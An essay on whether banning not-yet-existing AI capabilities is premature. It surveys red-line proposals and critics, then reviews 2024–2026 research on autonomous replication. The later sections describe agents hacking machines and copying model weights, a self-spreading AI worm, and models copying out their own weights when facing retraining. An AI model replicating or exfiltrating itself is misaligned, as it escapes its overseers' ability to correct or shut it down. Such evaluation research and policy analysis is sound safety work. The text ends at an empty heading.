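# The prematurity objection to banning AI capabilities that do not yet exist

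## What does it mean to ban an AI capability that does not yet exist?

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that the parties judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Since 2024, groups of scientists, campaigners and a few senior officials have asked governments to agree on such prohibitions internationally. Some of the proposed prohibitions concern abilities that no AI system was known to have when the requests began, such as copying itself onto other computers without permission. These would be pre-emptive prohibitions, which lawmakers adopt before anyone has built or used the thing they ban. The prematurity objection is that nobody should ban a capability until it exists and people understand it. The objection's strength depends partly on what a proposal would forbid, and the proposals differ widely.

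### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign that more than 300 public figures have signed, sorts red lines into two groups. Red lines on uses bind people and organisations, for example by forbidding them to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI or to use it for social scoring. Red lines on behaviours restrict what the system itself does, so they bind whoever designs it.

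An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses surveillance to illustrate the difference. Under a ban on the use, a system can be capable of following people through public streets, but nobody may deploy it to do so. Under a ban on the behaviour, the developer must build the system so that it never tracks its owner's neighbours, even if the owner tells it to or tries a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round the safeguards.

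The second group includes two stricter kinds of rule, bans on capability and bans on development. A model that could copy itself to another machine, but never has, complies with a ban on the behaviour but breaches a ban on the capability. A ban on development applies even earlier, because a company breaks it by training the system, even in a sealed laboratory with no plan to release anything. The campaign's example on replication would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system "capable of replicating" itself, or of making itself significantly better, unless a human has explicitly authorised it. The organisers list this rule under behaviours, but it is a ban on capability and development.

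The burden of proof narrows the gap between these rules further. The OECD website's essayists want developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will stay inside the line. They compare this to nuclear power, where a regulator can demand a very low probability of failure before any operator knows how to design a plant that achieves it. They doubt that the makers of today's large language models could supply such proof ("probably they cannot"). A behavioural red line with that burden would therefore not be much milder than a ban on building, because it would keep current systems off the market until somebody invents a way to prove compliance.

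### The two capabilities at issue

Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself onto other computers and running there without human authorisation. A language model is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. To replicate, the system would have to get access to a suitable machine, by paying for it or breaking in, then transfer the file, install the software and start the copy. Companies routinely run many copies of one model at the same time, but the campaigners fear copying that nobody approved, because the people responsible for the original may be unable to switch off the copies.

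Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The systems would write training software, choose experiments and prepare data, as human researchers do now. The worry is that each generation could shorten the time to the next, and the people meant to check the results could fall behind. Unlike replication, recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. An engineer who uses a coding assistant to tidy up training software is already using AI to improve AI, and nobody proposes to ban that.

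Advocates often put self-replication and self-improvement into one sentence, or even one definition. An essay on the OECD website, for example, describes "autonomous self-replication" as an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval. The two are better treated separately, because a demonstration of one is little evidence of the other, and a rule designed for one may suit the other badly.

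### What the proposals ask for

An early and unusually blunt call for a ban came from the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Chinese and Western scientists who attended included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. According to the organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to ban the development of systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The proposal therefore prohibits development and covers both of the disputed capabilities. The organisers also reported that Chinese officials, who met the scientists on the second day, were enthusiastic, but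 this did not commit their government to anything.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. Its lead organisers were Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), both non-profits. Its launch release listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

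The Call is more definite about its deadline than about what should be banned. Its organisers say they endorse no specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions, so the replication ban appears only as an illustration. Their timetable was also more modest than the headline demand. Governments might endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July might define a clearer set. By December, either the General Assembly would welcome those red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. Even if every step had succeeded, a ban would still have been under negotiation in January 2027 rather than in force.

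A year later, the mood had changed and the matter had reached heads of government. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal by national leaders. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed it, according to the Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Three signed as foreign ministers and one, Ursula von der Leyen, as president of the European Commission.

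In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they do not ask for a ban. They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a rule or safeguard begins to apply, and in this proposal crossing one could lead to a meeting of states.

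Campaigners pressed for more within days. On 24 September, a coalition led by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, another non-profit, welcomed the leaders' appeal and asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) complains that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The coalition wants governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that outsiders verify. It also asks for an authority with power to enforce the rules, auditors who choose their own tests and publish freely, and negotiations that start immediately. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, a much smaller group than the one behind the Global Call.

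Two of these groups had led the 2025 campaign, which defined a red line as a limit that holds under any circumstances. They were now asking for a limit that ends once the capability becomes safe, which is a conditional moratorium. This is easier to defend against the charge of prematurity because it leaves room for later knowledge, but its effect depends on who decides what counts as safe. On the same day, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took a harder position. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he called for every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". The institute had also signed the coalition's milder text.

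### Who stayed away, and what governments have agreed

The list of leaders at the September launch did not include those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, France or the United Kingdom. President Trump made the American reason clear when he told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The same month, he gathered technology executives who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

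France, Japan and the United Kingdom did join the next effort, a declaration signed in Paris on 9 November by the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to systems for sharing information about incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The declaration treats loss of control as a risk to evaluate and reduce, but it prohibits no capability. Neither the United States nor China signed, and CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

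The UN has moved at a similar pace. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. Days later, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. The draft would affirm the UN's role in convening countries to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). A binding text would probably be hard to agree on, since 57 states voted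 against a resolution about where to hold discussions.

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had agreed on no international red line against autonomous replication or recursive self-improvement. They have some red lines on uses of AI. The campaign's organisers point to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, the practices banned by the European Union's AI Act, and a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent for capabilities is a voluntary pledge that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to name thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

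### Three senses of "does not yet exist"

People on both sides speak of capabilities that do not exist yet, and they can mean at least three things by it.

Sometimes "does not yet exist" means that nobody has ever seen the capability anywhere. The case for a ban then rests on forecasts, reasoning and evidence from weaker, related abilities. The Global Call's organisers spoke of autonomous replication this way. To explain the urgency of 2026, they cited a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts forecast that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Anyone drafting a treaty at that point would have had to describe the capability without an example to examine.

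A capability can also exist only in tests, where a system succeeds when researchers give it the opportunity under controlled conditions. Autonomous replication reached this stage in 2026. A critic who called it speculative in March 2024 may have been right then, but would be wrong to call it that today. The tests don't show whether a system could replicate against well-defended computers, or would try to outside an exercise, but they give people drafting a ban some evidence to examine.

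A ban can also cover technology that is available but that nobody yet uses in the way that worries people. Nuclear launch is the clearest example. Software that could recommend or order a launch is not far off, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), which reports Guterres's 24 November warning to the Security Council about AI in nuclear command systems, still describes the danger as one of "potential integration". A ban here is pre-emptive only because it comes before the practice. Little about the technology is speculative, and no company or army has to give up something it already depends on.

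Recursive self-improvement is hard to classify among these, and its opponents describe it inconsistently. The coalition of 24 September wrote about what self-improving AI "would" do, as if it were still to come. On the same day, Aguirre wanted a halt to its development. Four days later, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, urged pressure on companies to limit its "use". All three can be right if they mean different amounts of automation, from an assistant that writes part of the code to a research cycle that runs without people. Anyone who objects that recursive self-improvement does not exist yet has to say how much of that cycle must be automated before it counts.

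## What does the prematurity objection claim, and who makes it?

Critics who call a ban premature usually argue both that there is too little evidence the capability would cause harm and that nobody can define it well enough to ban it. Events can weaken one argument without affecting the other. For example, researchers got AI agents to copy themselves in tests in 2026, which weakened the claim that replication is conjecture, but anyone drafting a ban still had to distinguish a dangerous copy from a routine backup.

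### The argument from evidence

This argument has four premises, and critics often leave the last one unstated.

1. Nobody has observed the harm that the ban would prevent, so the case for it rests on conjecture.
2. The ban would have a definite cost, because it would stop useful research or products.
3. Nobody can estimate the ban's benefit well enough to show that it exceeds this cost.
4. Governments can wait for evidence and still act in time.

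The unstated premise matters because an unknown benefit may still be large. Not knowing is a reason to wait only if the evidence will come before the harm, or if the early harm will be small enough to repair.

Facts could settle each of these claims. A documented incident would refute the claim that nobody has observed the harm, and a successful laboratory test would weaken it. Critics can support the claim about a ban's drawbacks by naming projects that a particular text would stop. If forecasters publish dated predictions that turn out to be right, they will show that the benefit can be estimated. Whether governments can safely wait depends on how long they need to negotiate a ban and how quickly a capability goes from first demonstration to common use.

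### The argument from definition

1. A workable ban has to tell developers and inspectors, before anyone builds a system, whether the rules forbid it.
2. Nobody knows what form the technology will take, so nobody can yet say where the boundary lies.
3. A text written now will therefore be under-inclusive, which means that it misses dangerous systems, or over-inclusive, which means that it catches harmless ones.
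4. Governments will find such mistakes hard to correct once a treaty is in force.

A simple trial would test much of this objection. Several groups of engineers could use the same draft ban to sort descriptions of a few dozen systems into permitted and forbidden. The critics would have a strong case if the groups disagreed, or if they agreed on answers that permitted obviously dangerous systems. But the trial could cover only systems that people can already describe, and the critics worry most about those that nobody has imagined. Critics also have to show that the errors would be frequent or serious, because every law has borderline cases.

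### LeCun and the jet airliner

In June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the objection its best-known analogy. He told reporters in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both support red lines.

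In October 2023, he moved the date back to 1925, telling the Financial Times that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airliners in that year. In the interview, which Today in the Markets reposted, he said debate about existential risk was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could "even rival a cat" in its ability to learn. He also said that the models of the day could not plan or really reason, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* (2023).

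LeCun had "no question" that machines would one day surpass people in most areas (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, 2023), but he thought that several conceptual breakthroughs had to come first. His case is strongest as a point about engineering. People make a machine safe by building it, watching how it fails and fixing the faults, which they cannot do with a machine nobody has designed. He also thought that rules written too early would protect the largest companies from competitors.

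The jet engine comparison suits safety standards better than prohibitions. Anyone who writes maintenance rules for an engine has to know how it works, but a government can forbid an outcome without knowing which machine might produce it. The cat condition concerns general learning ability, while autonomous replication requires narrower skills, which a system could have and still learn far less well than a cat. LeCun's reassurance in June 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" assumes that every developer will recognise the danger in time and then stop, and proponents want a ban because they doubt this.

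By autumn 2026, LeCun was running his own company, AMI Labs, and was no more worried than before. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called such incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul on 12 October, he said that developing AI under proper safety standards was safer than building jets, and that progress was too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

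His argument has therefore changed. In 2023, he said that the dangerous system did not exist, and in 2026, he says that competent engineers can contain the systems that now exist. He may be right, but his claim is now about control rather than prematurity. It even suggests that governments could regulate sandboxes now, since bad ones are an existing problem with a known fix.

### Treaties, a California bill and federal policy

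McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, apply both arguments to international agreements. Keegan McBride lectures at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. On evidence, they call the feared catastrophes "hypothesized end-of-the-world scenarios" and cite research that they interpret as showing that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. On definition, they ask what "safe" or "aligned" AI would mean and who would decide. Because people within a single country disagree about this, McBride and Thierer see little hope of agreement between countries with different political values.

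They argue that nuclear weapons differed from AI because governments had a clear goal, to stop the weapons' spread and unjustified use, and inspectors could track the scarce, bulky components. The comparison helps their case because diplomats set that goal after the weapons existed. But the argument about the meaning of "aligned" works best against a treaty that requires AI to have good values. A ban on unauthorised copying would not require agreement on whose values are good, though it would require definitions of copying and authorisation.

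Much of McBride and Thierer's essay raises objections other than prematurity. They expect rival states to cheat, companies to refuse inspectors access to their models, and the United States to lose its lead if it accepts binding limits. These objections would apply equally to a ban on a capability that had already been demonstrated. New evidence about replication therefore can't resolve them, and a critic who relies on them is not arguing that the ban is premature.

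California's Senate Bill 1047 drew the same complaint, although it was not a ban. The bill would have required developers to test advanced models for safety, made them liable for some harms and created an oversight board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A legislative committee's analysis had described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and opponents disliked that focus. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, quote the phrase and report the critics' view that such bills draw attention away from problems AI already causes.

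Bareis and his co-authors also examined how well academics support their warnings. They searched two large indexes of scholarly literature in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined artificial general intelligence poorly or assumed that machines would become conscious. Papers commonly calculated probabilities of catastrophe, which the reviewers thought made guesses look precise. Almost no paper discussed the chips, data centres and investment that such systems would need. The philosopher David Thorstad was among the exceptions. He argues that extraordinary claims about runaway machine intelligence need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

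The review is a fair warning against using "superintelligence" in a treaty without defining it. It is less useful for judging a replication ban, since a paper about machine consciousness offers little evidence about whether an agent can copy files to another computer. The search also predates the 2026 tests, and the reviewers acknowledge that its two indexes do not cover every scientific view.

In Washington, people defending federal AI policy now contrast real harms with speculative ones. The legal commentator Kristian Stout praised the Trump administration's legislative framework for AI as "focused on harms rather than speculative risks". Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, approvingly quotes this phrase, which is Stout's and not the framework's. Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, in a week when laboratory staff, American lawmakers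 and the EU were calling for limits (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Hugging Face break-in as the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Forlini notes that this view is close to LeCun's.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful version of the argument from evidence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to earlier technologies that people and institutions absorbed slowly. In a presentation of the same ideas, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

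Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make people less safe, a drawback that other critics often miss. Their sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), explains part of the reason. Nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous capability in few hands, depends on a single chokepoint, so it fails everywhere once somebody gets past it. They would rather invest in resilience, which means many separate defences across society that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself.

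Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they may be wrong. Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome, without probabilities, and they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving normally. But a median is a poor guide to rare disasters. People buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down. To defeat the case for a ban, Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that it would be bad policy even allowing for less likely outcomes. They attempt this with their argument about brittle chokepoints, which is stronger than their argument from slow change.

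By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had moved further from any suggestion that the danger was imaginary. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announces their new research organisation and calls advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology". They still expect slow-moving institutions to limit the pace of change, but they also say that society needs evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement, so they treat it as an open question. Their disagreement with the campaigners is now partly about whether there is time to collect that evidence first.

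### How an "if" becomes a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a general case against this kind of forecasting long before the dispute over AI red lines. In *If and Then* (2007), which discusses the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, he described a pattern in which an author starts with a possibility ("if this technology ever arrives"), begins to treat it as inevitable, and ends with a consequence that demands attention now.

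One of his examples is immortality. It is fair to say that if doctors could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. In another example, from the draft minutes of a workshop, paralysed patients could send 40 bits a minute through a brain-computer interface, up from 2 bits in 2002, and with similar progress might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nobody had shown that progress would continue at that rate.

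Nordmann makes three main objections to the habit. First, he argues that foresight of this kind rests on credulity and sleight of hand, so nobody ought to take it seriously. Second, ethical concern is scarce, so attention to incredible futures leaves less for present problems. Third, he argues that the resulting questions make no sense, because people today have no sound standpoint from which to judge a transformed humanity. He also criticises writers who reverse the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to justify their refusal to prepare for an unknowable future. As an example, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that nobody could safely assume that human-level AI would not exist in 2050, so it was important to consider that people might build it within 50 years. Nordmann thinks this treats a lack of knowledge as a reason for concern.

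A campaigner makes the same mistake by arguing that self-improving AI could escape control and that governments must therefore ban it now, without addressing how likely this is, how soon it might happen or whether a ban would help. But Nordmann's example is less convincing now. Even LeCun now grants that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, though he sees no path from them to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* (2026). People who took Bostrom's possibility seriously in 2007 had more time to prepare than those who dismissed it.

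Speculation can also be useful without justifying a ban. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues that it can draw attention to values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. A government can fund research on a possibility, or draft rules for it, without assuming it will happen.

### Critics of early bans who accept other rules

Most of these critics accept some regulation of AI. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, LeCun pointed out that companies using AI in industries such as pharmaceuticals would have to follow those industries' strict existing rules. He objected to regulating research and development. McBride and Thierer call international dialogue on AI safety wise and reject only binding constraints. According to the legal review site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does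 not extend to laws on harms that AI causes today, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Thierer set out his position in more detail before a congressional committee (Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*). He attacked European rules as "preemptive and precautionary" and warned that AI development would suffer if the United States had dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk". He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, but was open to new federal requirements on transparency and liability. He also wanted a federal centre to oversee the safety of those models, with more money and authority if necessary. He has also argued for a "learning period" before states regulate AI.

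Someone who calls a replication ban premature accepts, at least in principle, that the right time for one could come. People who oppose every AI rule, by contrast, will oppose the ban whatever the tests show. If a critic who called the ban premature still objects after researchers have demonstrated and understood the capability, the critic must have another reason, perhaps the burden the ban would impose or distrust of rival states. Those may be good reasons, but they need their own defence.

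### When is a forecast more than speculation?

Proponents of early action reply that a forecast with dates and stated reasons is more than speculation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, relies on two forecasts the group had already published. In one, its researchers explain why they expect a decisive advance within two to ten years, and in the other, they explain why they think a profound jump in capabilities would follow. Readers can dispute the assumptions and check the dates against events.

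A worried forecaster can also avoid the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann describes. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", and added, "We also might not." He treats their arrival as a possibility throughout the passage. Anyone who bases a ban on that possibility still has to explain why it is enough to justify one.

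Nordmann's view of global warming forecasts provides a useful standard. He did not object to them, because the public and politicians had satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before looking for ways to slow it. The forecasts assumed no new capability or scientific breakthrough.

Autonomous replication comes fairly close to that standard. In the 2024 forecasts that the Global Call cited, experts gave dates for its arrival. In 2026, Jack Clark described an agent that broke into a system and copied itself in about 37% of attempts, though it had ready-made tools and ran in a test environment. Recursive self-improvement is further from meeting the standard. A runaway process would require each improvement to make the next one easier, and Thorstad objects that research tends to yield less for the same effort over time. A forecaster has to show that AI can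 overcome this, and extrapolating past trends is not enough.

To justify an early ban, proponents would have to show that the forecast extends a measured trend and that the capability would cause serious harm outside a test. They would also need wording for the ban that reduces this harm and that different engineers apply in the same way. Critics would have to name the valuable work that this wording would stop. They would also have to say in advance what observation would make a ban timely, using a more measurable standard than rivalling a cat, and show that governments could still act after seeing it. Acting in time could be difficult, because even the Global Call's hopeful timetable allowed about 15 months before negotiations would start.

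## Do the capabilities in question still not exist?

Autonomous replication is no longer pure conjecture. Since May 2026, researchers have watched AI systems break into one computer after another and leave working copies of themselves behind. But the researchers had told the systems to do this and had chosen easy targets. Whether critics can still say the capability does not exist depends on how much of the danger a test has to reproduce.

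### Early tests of replication

A 2023 paper named the concern "autonomous replication and adaptation". *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) still uses the term. Early experiments tested only parts of the process.

In December 2024, Pan's team at Fudan University announced that AI had already crossed the "self-replicating red line". In the team's tests, two open-weight models, which anyone can download, made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique published a few weeks later, answered "yes and no" to whether this was a concern. It identified gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies went to a separate file system. The models had copied themselves without having to get into anyone else's computer.

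In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke self-replication into parts. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which test whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), install itself on other computers and stay there. The team concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. AISI reported that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. It did not claim that a model that passed every part could replicate itself.

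### The demonstrations of 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments that tested the whole process. The researchers, from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told an AI agent to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted an attempt as a success only if the copy responded to requests. The table shows the results for the first target, and the success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

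| Model | Model it had to copy | Refusals | Successes in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
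| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The study's most striking result is the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months, but Claude was copying another model, not itself. Agents running on Claude or GPT had no access to their own weights, so the team had them copy an open-weight Qwen model. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and their highest success rate was 33%.

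Most of Claude's improvement had little to do with hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the model's weights in only eight, while Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36. The newer model was much better at moving and installing very large software, which is ordinary work for a systems administrator. A developer could hardly remove that skill without making the product worse.

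Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The team rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and launched it. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy reached the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the team stopped the experiment. One chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. In a laboratory version with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, excluding refusals.

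Palisade's team told its agents what to target. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which a worm, malicious software that spreads by copying itself, had a whole network to explore. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, to work out a separate attack for each machine. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, it took administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

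Only 44% of the worm's break-in attempts succeeded, but other copies retried the difficult machines until one got in. A low success rate per attempt, such as the Qwen models had in Palisade's test, is therefore weak reassurance if a system can keep trying.

The worm had more human help than Palisade's agents. Guan and colleagues wrote special tools for copying and installing it, and it used them to replicate on 88% of the machines it had taken over. In the main runs, the copies relied on a shared pool of chips to run the language model, so the worm's program spread but the model did not. In a separate test, copying the model worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The team calls the self-replicating worm "not a theoretical concern but a present capability", which is fair for a worm that people design and release on purpose.

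### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's copies needed servers with powerful AI chips, which are still a small fraction of the machines on the internet. In October, Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, investigated whether household devices could host a copy instead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a 100-token answer would take more than four minutes. A smaller model set up a working AI model on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

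The researchers also built a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told a worm to spread through it. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Z.ai has signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. The simulated devices had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman called the result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were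 too small for it.

Kurtzer is largely right about this experiment. A model that installs software on devices too small to run the model has not copied itself there. Zhou and Freeman also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which Saxton (2026) quotes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. But Kurtzer's criticism does not apply to Palisade's chain, in which a model did break into other machines and copy itself.

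The October study is more useful for its prediction. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. They roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They expect a replicator built on such models to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to eradicate because it would have no central off switch.

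### What nobody has shown

None of these systems faced serious defences. Each of Palisade's targets had one easy flaw and stored login details where an intruder could find them. Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw in every machine on their network, and none of the machines ran antivirus software, intrusion detection or an active firewall. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips and that current open-weight models can break into, but they did not test this.

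Nor has anyone shown that a replicator could survive for long while people tried to remove it. The worm ran for a week, and its copies shared work so that the rest could carry on if some machines dropped out, but no security team was trying to stop it. Palisade's researchers point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and a transfer of that size could expose the intruder. At a company that works with AI, though, the transfer might look routine.

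The third gap is about what systems do without instructions. By December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have seen models attempt it without a direct order, but in circumstances the researchers had arranged. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a computing cluster. They also cite a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, which had been trained on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

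How much this gap helps the critics depends on the danger they have in mind. Whether systems ever replicate unprompted matters a great deal for the risk of AI escaping its developers' control, but much less for crime or sabotage, because a person can tell the system to replicate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

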